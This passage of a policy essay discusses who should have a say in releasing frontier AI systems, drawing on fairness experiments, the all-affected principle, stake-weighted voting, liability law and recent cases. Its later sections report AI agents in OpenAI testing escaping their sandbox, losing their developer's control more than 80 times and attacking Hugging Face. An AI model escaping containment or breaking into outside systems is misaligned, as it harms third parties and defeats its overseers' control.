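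But 28 of those 35 were proposers, who had no veto to lose and preferred a procedure in which the responder couldn't refuse them. Only seven of the 25 responders chose to give up their own veto (the article's text says twelve at one point), while three wanted to keep it and fifteen didn't mind. The "voice" they kept was also limited, because the computer recorded whether they agreed but never told the proposer. If the proposer stands for a developer and the responder for a reviewer, the experiment unsurprisingly shows that developers would like to do without the reviewer.

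Self-interest may also explain some of the proposers' choices. A student who expected all four randomly drawn responders to accept might still have put the chance of acceptance as low as 80 per cent. Under the experiment's rules, a purely selfish proposer would pay the 15 cents to remove the veto if they thought the chance of refusal was above 10 per cent. Chlaß and colleagues have a good answer for the yes-no game. Slightly more proposers expected universal acceptance in the ultimatum game than in the yes-no game, so selfish proposers should have preferred the ultimatum game, but most proposers with a preference chose the yes-no game. The objection is harder to dismiss for the dictator game, because the proposer can't be refused there.

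The students also took a test by the psychologist Georg Lind, in which they rated how far they agreed with 24 arguments about two moral dilemmas. Some arguments appeal to reward or punishment, some to social norms or other people's expectations, and some to equal rights under a social contract. Among the students who expected the same result either way, proposers who relied more on arguments about equal rights were more likely to prefer the yes-no game. This fits the idea that they cared about the distribution of rights, because the players have the same number of strategies in the yes-no game but not in the ultimatum game.

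However, the same kind of reasoning was also associated with a preference for the ultimatum game, among both proposers and responders. Chlaß and colleagues suggest that these students valued its openness, since the responder knows what has been proposed. So a belief in equal rights seems to make people care about the procedure without determining which one they choose. The samples here are very small (only four proposers preferred the ultimatum game), and the link is a correlation. Students who preferred the dictator game gave a different reason, that neither player could end up with nothing.

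Some students were willing to give up more than 15 cents. Among those who expected the procedures to lead to different results, one group of responders chose the yes-no game even though they said they expected to earn about 98 units more in the ultimatum game. That is almost 3 euros, half of the total at stake. The choice was again associated with reasoning about equal rights.

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz studied people who already had power. Participants stated how good another person's decision would have to be before they would let that person decide for them. They then valued the resulting gambles with no decision attached. Most had demanded a better gamble for giving up control than they would have needed if they had cared only about the money. This supports the view that decision rights have a value of their own, but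 that applies to developers too. If a law gives outsiders a veto, the developer loses something it values, which at least partly offsets the outsiders' satisfaction at having the right.

### Resentment at unequal rules

Sugden and Wang (2020), in *Equality of opportunity and the acceptability of outcome inequality*, object that counting a player's options ignores what the options are. On their definition, players have equal opportunities if they could swap positions without changing anything except who gets what. In their example, Arthur likes boxing and Betty likes opera. If both go to the boxing, he gets 3 and she gets 2. If both go to the opera, she gets 3 and he gets 2. If they go to different places, both get nothing. When they end up at the boxing, Betty is worse off but can't blame the rules, because she would have got 3 if she had insisted on the opera and Arthur had given way. If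 boxing were worth 4 to Arthur and opera were still worth 3 to Betty, she could complain that he had an opportunity she lacked.

The two definitions give different answers for the yes-no game. Chlaß and colleagues count its decision rights as equal because both players have two strategies. But the proposer can give the responder 180 units and keep 20, and the responder can't do the reverse, so the players don't have equal opportunities in Sugden and Wang's sense. The same is true of most procedures where a developer proposes and a reviewer answers. Sugden and Wang's definition suits games where people compete in similar roles better than it suits a release decision.

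Sugden and Wang studied how people react to an inequality that nobody deliberately chose. Participants first played a card game in which the higher card won. Under the fair rules, both players had the same number of chances to replace a card, and under the unfair rules, one player had more. According to Chlaß (2026), in *Purely Procedural Preferences in Auctions*, the winner then received nine lottery tickets for a money prize and the loser three. In the Vendetta Game that followed, the players could take turns taking three tickets from each other, but two of the three were destroyed each time. If the loser took three and the winner retaliated once, the loser would be left with one ticket and the winner with seven.

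Players took more from each other after the unfair rules than after the fair ones, although the inequality was nine tickets to three in both cases. This was true even of players who had benefited from the unfair rules. However, 32.5 per cent of the losers never started a vendetta. Resentment is a plausible explanation, because players who reported more anger in an earlier experiment with a similar game also took more, but Sugden and Wang didn't set out to test the motives.

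Chlaß disputes these results. She argues that the extra replacement cards were real opportunities only if they affected the chance of winning, in which case the players may have been angry about their poorer prospects rather than about the rules. She also points out that the Vendetta Game isn't neutral, because the loser moves first and usually has more options than the winner. And an extra replacement card is worth less to someone who already holds a high card, so the unfairness varied between pairs.

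The argument about prospects is serious, and it limits what the experiment can show about rules as such. The asymmetry in the Vendetta Game is less damaging. It was present after both versions of the card game, so it can't by itself explain why players took more after the unfair one. For release decisions, it may not matter much whether people resent the unequal rules or the poorer chances that come with them, because an affected party with no say in a release usually has both complaints.

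Chlaß also replies to Sugden and Wang's criticism of the earlier experiment. They had written that her way of counting decision rights leaves out dominated strategies, which are options that are never better for a player than some other option. She answers that it includes them. For example, the responder's four strategies in the ultimatum game include refusing everything, which no selfish responder would choose.

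Chlaß's paper also includes an auction experiment with 286 students, which she first presented in 2010. The buyer knew an item's value and could offer any price from 0 to 10, while the seller didn't know it and could only accept or refuse. Buyers who relied more on arguments about equal rights tended to offer more than the price a selfish seller should accept. A one-unit higher score on those arguments raised the chance of an offer in the most generous of three categories by 5.7 percentage points. Sellers with higher scores were less likely to accept some of the very low offers, particularly when the buyer could probably afford more. Chlaß interprets the extra money as compensation for the seller's weaker rights.

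This result is relevant to liability because it suggests that people may accept a payment in place of equal rights. But the seller had less information as well as fewer options, so the auction alone can't show which inequality the buyers were paying for. Chlaß cites her later study with Gerhard Riener, in which people gave up money to equalise decision rights but not information. The experimenter also couldn't control the test scores, and people who reason about equal rights may differ in other ways that make them generous.

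### A choice that everyone shares

All these experiments involve two people who divide something, whereas everyone gets the same AI release. Caiata and colleagues model such shared choices as a multi-agent bandit, a standard problem in machine learning in which a program repeatedly picks one of several options and every agent receives a reward that depends on the option. A policy assigns a probability to each option. An agent's decision share is the total probability the policy assigns to that agent's favourite option or options.

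Caiata and colleagues call a policy for N agents procedurally fair if its probability can be divided into N equal shares, with each agent's share going entirely to the options that agent likes best. Equivalently, for every group of agents, the options that at least one member likes best must together have a probability of at least the group's share of the population. Second choices don't count. They defend this with the example of two children in a car. If one always gets the better back seat while the other alternates between the front seat and the worse back seat, they may be equally happy on average, but only one of them ever sits in front.

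Suppose three agents choose between options A and B. The first two get 1 from A and 0 from B, and the third gets 0 from A and 1 from B. Equal influence requires choosing A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. A policy that picks each option with probability 1/2 scores 5/6, because the third agent's 1/3 share fits within B's probability, but the first two agents' combined 2/3 share exceeds A's probability, leaving 1/6 of the total influence missing.

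The same example shows why different ideas of fairness conflict. The program would maximise total welfare by always picking A, but equalise expected rewards by picking A and B equally often. Equal influence requires neither policy. Caiata and colleagues prove that in some cases no policy can fully satisfy equal influence together with either of the other two aims, so somebody has to decide which aim matters more.

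Caiata and colleagues also found that equal influence usually reduces total welfare only slightly. In 7,776 artificial cases, with two to ten agents and two to ten options, procedurally fair policies achieved on average 97 per cent of the highest possible welfare. Policies designed for other goals scored between 0.67 and 0.87 on procedural fairness. In a case based on how 50 real people ranked four options, the fair policy achieved 90 per cent of the highest possible welfare, while the policy that maximised welfare scored only 0.38 on fairness.

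These averages depend on how the researchers generated the rewards. In the artificial cases the rewards lay between 0 and 1 and clustered around 0.5, so an agent's second choice was seldom terrible and no option was a disaster. In the three-agent example, equal influence achieves only 5/3 of a possible 2, or 83 per cent. In another, more troubling example, one agent gets 1 from A and 0.99 from B, and the other gets nothing from A and 1 from B. Equal influence requires picking A half the time, so the nearly indifferent agent gains 0.005 on average and the other loses 0.5. Caiata and colleagues accept such losses for the sake of representation, but this loss is large and protects a right that its holder hardly needs. One could instead weight influence by what each person has at stake.

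### A lottery over an irreversible release

Suppose three equally large groups must decide about the flaw-finding system. Two want a full release, and the third, which includes the water company, wants a hold. Giving the groups equal influence leads to a lottery in which the developer releases the system with probability 2/3 and holds it back with probability 1/3.

For a hosted system this needn't be absurd. The developer could make the system available two-thirds of the time, or in two-thirds of the places, and each group would get its share. But if the decision is about publishing the weights, a single draw for release is final, while after a hold the groups can draw lots again for the next proposal. The chance that three independent draws all lead to a hold is 1/27, or less than 4 per cent. So the group that wanted a hold has almost no influence over the final result, even though it has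 one-third of the influence in each draw.

A bandit program can correct its mistakes because it chooses many times and a bad choice affects only one round. That is a sensible assumption for showing advertisements or allocating computer time, but not for harms that can't be undone. The model also can't represent a harm far larger than any of the benefits, because its rewards range from 0 to 1. If a full release could lead to deaths, groups differ in more than which option they prefer.

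Counting only favourites creates another problem. Suppose each group would get 1 from its favourite option, 0.9 from a limited release to security firms, and 0 from its least favourite. The lottery gives the two groups that favour release an expected 2/3 each and the third group 1/3. A limited release would give all three 0.9, but equal influence gives it no chance of being chosen because it is nobody's favourite. The groups would surely agree on it if they could talk to each other, so a right to negotiate or propose conditions would serve them better than an equal share in a lottery.

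### From 15 cents to a frontier system

The experiments give fairly good evidence that some people care about who decides, even when they expect the same result, but little evidence of how much they care when the stakes are high. Almost any reason would justify offering 15 cents out of 6 euros, and only about a fifth of the students who expected equal results did so. Nobody can estimate from this how many months of delay, or how much additional danger, the public would accept in exchange for a vote on AI releases.

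Responders in these games also had very little need for the veto's protection, because the proposer could never keep more than half. A water company that gave up a veto over the flaw-finding system would risk its pumps, so the responders' indifference doesn't show that affected parties would be indifferent. It also doesn't show that they would want a veto for its own sake, since the company's desire for protection is enough to explain why it would want one.

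People in the laboratory also used their rights themselves, whereas most affected parties would have a regulator, an auditor or an elected body act for them in a release decision. A person who likes to make their own choices may get little satisfaction from an official's right to refuse, and one vote among millions also gives them little choice. The closest evidence comes from Switzerland, where Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer found in 2005 that people in cantons with stronger rights of democratic participation were more satisfied with their lives. But Chlaß and colleagues point out that such satisfaction may come partly from better policies.

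It's therefore reasonable to treat a fair say as a benefit in its own right, but one that is easily outweighed. If liability and an informed veto would lead to the same limited release at the same cost, the water company's wish to take part in the decision is a good reason to choose the veto. That wish wouldn't justify a procedure that led to more broken pumps.

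## Who counts as affected, and how much say each should have

Before affected parties can have a say, someone has to decide who they are. Many political theorists start from the all-affected principle, the idea that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, mention an early version in Justinian's law code, which required that what touches all similarly be approved by all. In 1970 the political scientist Robert Dahl applied the principle to governments. Later writers extended it to companies, charities and even individuals, and the claim that affected parties should have a say in AI releases depends on that extension.

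The principle also leaves open what kind of influence people should have. Fung and Gray count a vote, a chance to speak at a council meeting, and even a decision-maker's duty to review how its choice affects others as forms of influence. So a hearing before each release, where people can speak but have no right to decide, could satisfy a weak version of the principle.

### Which effects count

In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby (2020) ask whether a decision must actually affect a person's interests for that person to count as affected, or whether a probable or merely possible effect is enough. They also ask whether every interest counts or only especially significant ones.

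The version that requires an actual effect is circular, as the political theorist Frederick Whelan pointed out in 1983, because whom a decision affects depends on what people decide. Suppose the only choice is between releasing the flaw-finding system in full and not releasing it. If the developer decides alone, it releases the system and criminals wreck the pumps, so the water company should have had a say. If the company has a say and stops the release, the pumps run as before, so the decision hasn't affected the company and it had no claim to take part.

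An earlier decision could settle the membership, but someone would first have to settle who takes part in that decision, and so on without end. Whelan concluded that this boundary problem limits where democracy can apply. Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, replies that Whelan overlooks the difference between democracy as a method of deciding and democracy as an ideal. Even though a vote can't determine who may vote in it, we might still use the ideal to work out who ought to. The regress matters less in practice for AI releases because an existing legislature can name the parties, though it will probably think first of its own voters.

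Robert Goodin avoids the circularity by counting everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, since that group is the same whatever people decide. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), he accepts the consequence that nearly everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on nearly everything. This sounds less absurd for a system that can find flaws in software used everywhere than for a town's parking rules, but it doesn't help a legislator decide whom to invite. Goodin also notes that under principles from international law and public economics, affected people are owed less than a share in the decision.

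Counting only parties that would probably be affected would shorten the list. It would still include the water company with old software, but not a farmer with a well and no computer. But someone has to estimate the probabilities, and the developer usually has the best evidence. In *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, Mark Warren narrows the list differently, by counting only effects on essential interests in self-development and self-determination. Losing the water supply would surely affect those interests, but a slightly worse chatbot would not.

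A rival principle is that people should have a say in decisions they are subject to. In *Who Should Decide?* (2024), Laura Valentini distinguishes two meanings of "subject to": someone forces you to act by threatening sanctions, or someone claims authority over you and gives you commands. A developer that releases a model does neither to the water company, so the company has no claim under either meaning. The developer would have a claim if a government ordered it to hold a model back. Valentini rejects the principle as a general rule, because you are entitled to have the police keep a stranger out of your flat without giving the stranger a say in your decision.

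### Nozick's rejected suitors

Nozick denied that people have a general right to a say in what affects them. His argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* has five steps:

1. If four men propose to a woman, her choice importantly affects all four.
2. She has the right to choose, and none of them has a right to vote on whom she marries.
3. So a decision can importantly affect people without giving them a right to a say in it.
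4. Other ways of affecting people, such as killing them or stealing from them, violate their rights. Morality forbids these acts, so there is nothing to vote on.
5. Once we set aside the choices that someone else has a right to make and the acts that violate rights, few if any important decisions remain.

In another of Nozick's examples, the musicians in Arturo Toscanini's orchestra depended on him for their income but had no right to a say in whether he retired. Similarly, a group that borrows your bus for a year may come to depend on it, but they can't vote on whether you get it back. A developer could make the same argument when it withdraws a hosted model, provided it told users at the start that the arrangement was temporary. Nozick does allow that the person who decides may have a duty to consider the effects on others.

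In *Membership within and beyond Borders* (2024), Joseph Carens agrees that the suitors have no claim to take part in the woman's decision, but he points out that the example obscures how little freedom she had. When Nozick wrote, the law did not let her marry another woman, and life was hard for women who stayed single. Other people had already decided which options she had, partly through democratic laws. A developer's freedom to release also depends on laws that other people made, such as the rules of liability and intellectual property, so simply saying that the decision belongs to the developer assumes much of what is in dispute.

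The example of the woman and her suitors shows that being deeply affected by a decision is not enough to give someone a right to a say in it. It also shows what is wrong with some complaints about AI releases. A translator who loses clients because a new model translates well has suffered a serious loss, but the clients were free to leave, just as the woman was free to refuse her suitors. The translator may have a good claim to help from the state, but it would have to rest on something other than the size of the loss.

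The water company's complaint differs from the rejected suitor's because he never had a claim to the marriage, while the company has a claim that nobody wreck its pumps. A release that makes wrecked pumps more likely puts that claim at risk. Nozick's fifth step treats every decision as either within someone's rights or a violation of someone else's, but a small chance of a violation fits neither description well. Treating every such chance as wrong would rule out driving a car, while ignoring risk until harm occurred would let a developer release anything. Somebody therefore has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and Nozick thought there were hardly any important decisions like this that rights don't already settle.

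A defender of the developer could say that criminals wreck the pumps and the developer only makes a tool, like a company that supplies locksmiths. This argument is somewhat persuasive when the tool is mostly useful for honest work and the developer has taken reasonable precautions. It is less persuasive when the developer's own tests have shown what criminals could do with the system, and it doesn't apply to the break-in at Hugging Face, because the developer's own agents broke in.

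The risk of harm to others distinguishes a release from a refusal of marriage, but it doesn't establish a right to decide. A safety standard or full compensation might satisfy the water company's claim, and whether the company may refuse a risk it hasn't consented to is a separate question. Valentini separates who should make a decision from how they should make it, and thinks other people's interests usually matter to how it is made. For example, a woman should be considerate of the suitors she turns down, but they have no vote in her decision. Valentini thinks the right decision-maker depends on the values at stake and on what is practical, so no single principle will identify the right one in every case.

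### Power in proportion to stakes

Even if a release gives many people a claim to a say, they needn't all have equal power. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, propose that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes". A person's stake is how much the decision affects their interests. Brighouse and Fleurbaey measure interests by how well a person's life goes, not just by money, and they don't give anyone extra power merely for feeling strongly.

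They regard equal votes in a national election as a special case, justified because citizens have roughly equal stakes in who governs. Local government follows from the same idea, since residents have the most at stake in local matters. So does freedom of thought, because nobody else has a comparable stake in what you believe.

This doesn't by itself answer Nozick, because the rejected suitors also have a lot at stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that measuring stakes requires a theory of justice, and such a theory could explain why a suitor's disappointment gives him no power over the woman's choice. But people who disagree about justice will then disagree about who has a stake in a release and how large it is.

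Brighouse and Fleurbaey support their proposal with a theorem about voting. Let I(x) measure how well a person's interests fare under option x, and let f adjust this measure to give priority to people who are badly off. In a vote between x and y, each person's vote has the weight |f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|. If everyone votes for the option that better serves their own interests, the winner is the option with the larger total of f(I) across all voters. This is because the weight of the votes for x is the sum of the gains in f(I) from choosing x instead of y, and the weight of the votes for y is the sum of the losses. If the gains are larger, x has the larger total.

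If f is the square root, for example, someone who rises from 100 to 121 has a stake of 1, since the square root rises from 10 to 11. Someone who falls from 25 to 16 also has a stake of 1. The poorer person's loss of 9 therefore counts as much as the richer person's gain of 21.

For example, suppose releasing the flaw-finding system would affect 100 people. The invented numbers below show how good each result is for each person compared with no release, without any extra priority for the badly off.

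| Group | People | Full release | Limited release | Stake in the choice between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 60 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Exposed non-users | 30 | −4 | 1 | 5 |
| Developer's employees | 10 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The users are small businesses that want to test their own software. The non-users at risk are people who depend on the water company and other utilities with old systems. Everyone gains something from a limited release, because security firms then repair software that many people rely on.

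If each person has one vote, full release wins 70 to 30. If votes are weighted by stakes, full release gets 100, with 60 × 1 = 60 from the users and 10 × 4 = 40 from the employees. Limited release wins with 30 × 5 = 150 from the exposed non-users. Limited release also has the higher total benefit, 190 compared with 140.

The weights have to change with the decision. In the choice between full and limited release, the exposed non-users hold 150 of the 250 votes, or 60 per cent. In a choice between limited release and none, each of them has a stake of only 1, so they hold 30 of 190 votes, about 16 per cent. A fixed share of seats on a release board would therefore give them too little power over the choice they care about most, or too much over the other.

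*The All-Affected Principle and the Question of Asymmetry* argues that whether people who only stand to gain should have a say depends on why affected people should have a say at all. If only losses counted, the 30 exposed non-users would decide alone, even if each of them risked very little and the users stood to gain a great deal. Loss would also be hard to define. A patient who could have had a new treatment loses something if the developer holds the system back, even though the patient is no worse off than before.

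People who are exposed to an AI system's risks but don't use it still have a better case for a formal right than users do. A user who dislikes the terms can often switch to another developer, but switching does not protect anyone from the effects of a cyberattack on the local water supply. Brighouse and Fleurbaey treat the ability to leave as a form of influence, but doubt that it can replace a say when people need to convey complicated interests.

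### Disputed and overstated stakes

The result in the example depends heavily on each exposed non-user's stake of 5. Suppose that figure comes from an estimate that full release adds a 10 per cent chance of a loss of 50 to each of them. If the developer's experts put the added chance at only 5 per cent, each stake falls to 2.5, the group has 75 votes, and full release wins by 100 to 75. The outcome changes at just under 7 per cent. Few people would claim to know the chance of a cyberattack that precisely, so whoever estimates the risk decides the outcome before anyone votes.

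Brighouse and Fleurbaey consider the related objection that nobody would need a vote if the stakes were already known. They answer that we often know roughly how much people have at stake but not which option they favour. That is true of many local decisions, such as where to build a road. But with a frontier AI system, it is usually obvious which option each party favours, and the parties disagree about how large the danger is.

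People also have a reason to exaggerate their stakes. If the ten employees claimed a stake of 10 each instead of 4, full release would win by 160 to 150. Capping each stake at 5 would stop them, because their side's total could then reach only 110. But the 60 users could still win by claiming 2 each instead of 1. And if everyone claimed the maximum, all votes would be equal again and full release would win as easily as it did at the start. Once the weights are fixed, voters have no reason to misstate their preferences, so most of the lying and lobbying will happen before then.

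Precise weights are therefore a poor basis for a release procedure. Brighouse and Fleurbaey don't insist on them, and consider it essential only that people with more at stake have more power. A law could apply this principle by giving people who face severe harm a right to delay a release, and users who face a minor inconvenience only a right to comment. People would still dispute who belongs in which category, but a small error in estimating someone's stakes would change the result less often.

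### People in other countries

A hospital in Nairobi that runs the same software as a hospital in Ohio may have as much at stake in a release. Neither Goodin's version of the all-affected principle nor stake-weighted power gives a reason to treat the two hospitals differently, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey say their principle calls for some kind of world government. Fung and Gray illustrate the problem with a novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet, which benefits some countries and brings worse storms to others. Even if a well-run American government approved the project with its citizens' full support, people in the countries with worse storms would have no democratic way to influence it.

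In April 2026 Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos Preview model too dangerous for public release. Through a project called Glasswing, it let only the US government and a few dozen cybersecurity vendors and large technology companies test the model. The model had reportedly found flaws in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades (Mondaq, 2026). Anyone who ran those systems had an interest in repairing them before attackers got a comparable tool. A dispute followed over which countries' firms could receive the model for defence, and the White House refused to let Anthropic expand access. Firms and public bodies abroad could ask for access, but they had no standing in the decision and nowhere to appeal.

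A veto over release wouldn't have helped them, because they wanted to be included in a limited release. They also had little bargaining power. Fung and Gray recall Karl Marx's observation that the party with more at stake in a bargain typically has less power, often because its alternatives are worse. A small country's water utility may need access badly and have nothing to offer Anthropic in return.

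Valentini's comparison of two votes suggests what foreigners could reasonably ask for. As an Italian living in Britain in 2016, she couldn't vote in the Brexit referendum or the American presidential election. She thought the American election affected her more, but she felt more wronged by being excluded from the referendum. This was partly, she explains, because letting everyone affected vote for an American president would be impossible in the world as it is, while Britain could easily have let long-term European residents vote. She also felt that Britain had changed the terms on which she had moved there.

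A worldwide vote on every AI release would be about as impractical as a worldwide vote for president. But Anthropic was already vetting organisations for Glasswing, so it could have let foreign utilities apply under published criteria, given reasons for any refusal, and had someone outside the company review the decision. A right to use the model would go too far, since every additional recipient makes a leak more likely and some might use the model for attacks. A right to a fair hearing of the application would avoid those risks, although it would give applicants only modest power.

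Valentini's complaint about changed terms also applies to foreign users. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't separate them from American users, so it disabled the models for everyone until the government relented later that month. In a lawsuit described by Mondaq, the legal technology company Legion alleges that its Canadian teams' loss of access significantly harmed its business. Unlike the people who borrowed the bus in Nozick's example, Legion had no agreed end date for its access. That may justify notice and perhaps compensation, but it hardly justifies giving every foreign customer a vote on American security policy.

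### Who can act for affected people

Most affected people can't examine test results or attend meetings about a release, so someone has to act for them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept trustees for people who can't represent themselves, such as young children and future generations, and would choose the trustees most likely to take proper account of their interests. But the water company's customers are mostly competent adults who can't all take part because there are too many of them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey want people to represent themselves wherever possible, which suggests that these customers should at least have some control over who represents them.

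An auditor may know better than anyone whether a safeguard works, but Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that technical knowledge gives nobody a right to represent other people's interests. Experts may properly have great influence by persuading those who decide. An auditor gives evidence when it reports a 7 per cent risk, but it needs authority from the water company's customers to declare that risk acceptable for them.

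That authority must come from the people represented, directly or through a body they elect, and must cover the decision in question. An auditor that OpenAI invites into its laboratories has OpenAI's permission to inspect them, but no mandate from the public. A legislature could provide that mandate by creating a public auditor and defining its task. The legislature would have to specify whose interests the auditor must protect, because the users and the exposed non-users in the example want different things.

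The representative must also answer to these people. At a minimum, it has to publish its decisions and the reasons for them. An auditor bound by a broad confidentiality agreement can't do this, even if it keeps only a few details secret for good reasons. Someone must also be able to act on those reasons, such as a legislative committee that can question the auditor or a court that can review its decision.

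The people represented need a way to remove a representative who ignores them, and the developer must not have that power. A fixed term protects the auditor from the developer, but it also makes a bad auditor harder for the public to remove. A reasonable compromise would be to let an elected body dismiss the auditor during the fixed term for stated reasons, such as neglect or a conflict of interest, but not merely because it dislikes one decision.

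An elected government meets these conditions more easily, but only roughly and only for its own voters. An election covers hundreds of issues, so few people will vote out a government over one AI release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who negotiated with OpenAI over its restructuring, are both elected, but staff at a hospital in Nairobi can't vote for either. Kenya's government could represent the hospital if the release procedure gave foreign governments standing and if that government answered to its people. An official from a government that doesn't answer to its people may protect only the regime's computers.

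## Imposed risk and unaccountable power as grounds for a right to decide

In Nozick's example, a woman's suitors care greatly whom she marries, but that gives them no right to a say. So the size of an AI release's effects isn't enough to give people a right to decide on it. One possible ground for such a right is that a release puts people at risk without their consent. Another is that a few companies hold a great deal of power over everyone else and aren't accountable to them for how they use it.

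### The argument from imposed risk

The argument from risk has five premises:

1. A release can expose people to serious harm without their agreement.
2. Nobody may expose other people to serious harm without a justification that those people could accept.
3. Damages, fines and other later remedies don't protect people if the harm is irreversible, if nobody can trace it to the developer, or if it is larger than the developer can pay.
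4. When a release threatens harm of this kind, people need protection before it happens.
5. That protection must include a say for the people at risk.

It follows that people at risk from such a release should have a say in it beforehand.

The first premise is false for some releases. If a rival has already published an equally good tool for finding flaws in software, another one adds little to the danger the water company faces. OpenAI has also suggested that wide release can make everyone safer. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that if power is widely distributed, more people can help society withstand and recover from disruptions caused by AI. They compared this to how better roads, seat belts and traffic laws made driving safer without stopping people from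 driving.

A criminal can exploit a flaw on the day the flaw-finding system is released. The water company could use the system to repair its own software, but a utility with old software and few engineers may need months to do so. Limiting the release to security firms at first lets repairs begin before criminals can use the system. The comparison with cars also helps OpenAI less than it seems to, because governments made and enforced the traffic laws.

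The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson defends something close to the second premise. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he proposes that everyone has a prima facie right (one that holds unless something overrides it) not to be exposed to a risk of harm by other people. One objection is that such a right would forbid many ordinary activities. Every driver puts pedestrians at risk without asking them. The oral polio vaccine contains a live virus that often spreads to people who never agreed to take it. In rare cases the virus paralyses someone, yet the vaccine has prevented far more polio than it has caused.

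Requiring everyone's consent would be unworkable even if almost everyone were willing. Suppose a million people are at risk and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all of them agree is about 1 in 22,000.

Hansson avoids this result by making an exception for risks that are part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Pedestrians, for example, accept some danger from cars and in return get buses, ambulances and deliveries. Johann Frick reaches a similar view in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), using the example of a virus that will kill a million children. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full protection and a 0.1 per cent chance of death. Frick favours the second, although about a thousand children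 will probably die, because it is the better choice for every child before the outcome is known.

In the earlier example of 100 people and the flaw-finding system, a full release fails Hansson's test because each exposed non-user loses 4 from it but would gain 1 from a limited release. A developer could answer that the test applies to the whole system of risk-taking, so people who lose from one release may gain more from the next ten. That is a fair point, but the developer would still have to explain why those people can't have the later benefits without the earlier loss, when a limited release would have avoided that loss.

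### Liability and prior regulation

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compares liability with regulation, in which an authority enforces rules in advance. He considers who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the whole harm, whether the victims would actually sue, and how much each system costs to run. Knowledge and running costs usually favour liability, because a company generally understands its own activity better than an official does, and courts only handle cases where something goes wrong. But if a company can't pay for the harm, or doesn't expect anyone to sue, liability gives it too little reason to be careful, and regulation has the advantage.

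Both problems affect frontier AI systems. A water company may never learn which model an attacker used, and a developer who expects to pay for only part of the harm may prefer a full release, as the capped-liability calculation showed. The gap between the harm and the developer's payment widens as the harm grows. Suppose a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and the developer can pay at most $50 billion. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer's expected payment is only $5 million. Liability therefore gives the developer no reason to spend more than $5 million on prevention.

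The nuclear industry has faced the same problem for decades. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes its potential accidents as harms that could exceed any industry's ability to compensate. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits liability for a nuclear accident to the maximum insurance available to the industry. This helps victims get some money quickly, but as Kierans and colleagues note, it doesn't limit the damage an accident can do.

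In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages when a developer causes a near miss, a smaller harm that could have been a catastrophe. The developer would then pay for the risk while it still had the money. In the example, its expected payment falls $95 million short of the expected harm. If each release has a 1 in 100 chance of a near miss, courts could close the gap by adding $9.5 billion to the damages for each one. If near misses are ten times rarer, courts would have to add $95 billion, which is more than the developer has.

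A court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened. Even so, Weil's proposal considerably weakens the third premise for dangers that produce small accidents before large ones. But payment cannot undo deaths, and the proposal helps less with dangers that arrive without warning.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, is an example of a remedy that comes after the harm. The Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. It also alleges that, during experiments, OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes the safeguards it builds into the models it releases. According to the complaint, the company missed or ignored signs in the weeks before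 the attack on Hugging Face that its agents had escaped. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

California claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about how safely it developed and tested its models. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, which in California means a harm to a community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

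OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said in NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. This bears on whether California is treating the company fairly, but it may not be much of a legal defence. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 American case in which a tugboat without a working radio receiver lost its cargo. Most tugboats didn't have one either, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. Negligence isn't one of California's two claims, though a judge may well similarly ask which precautions were reasonable.

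The state wants court orders that would change OpenAI's conduct, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties. NPR also reports a request for monetary damages, which the complaint's title doesn't mention. The penalties are $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the total would be $400,000. That would be unlikely to make a large company delay a test by a week, though the total could be far higher if the court counted every customer OpenAI misled.

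The state filed the suit four months after the July attack, so the suit couldn't have prevented it. But the laws behind the suit were already in force, and the prospect of being sued evidently didn't make OpenAI secure its sandbox. This may only mean that the expected penalty was too small. The state has also had trouble finding out what happened. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) dates from 30 September, ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack. In its complaint, the state says the company has answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

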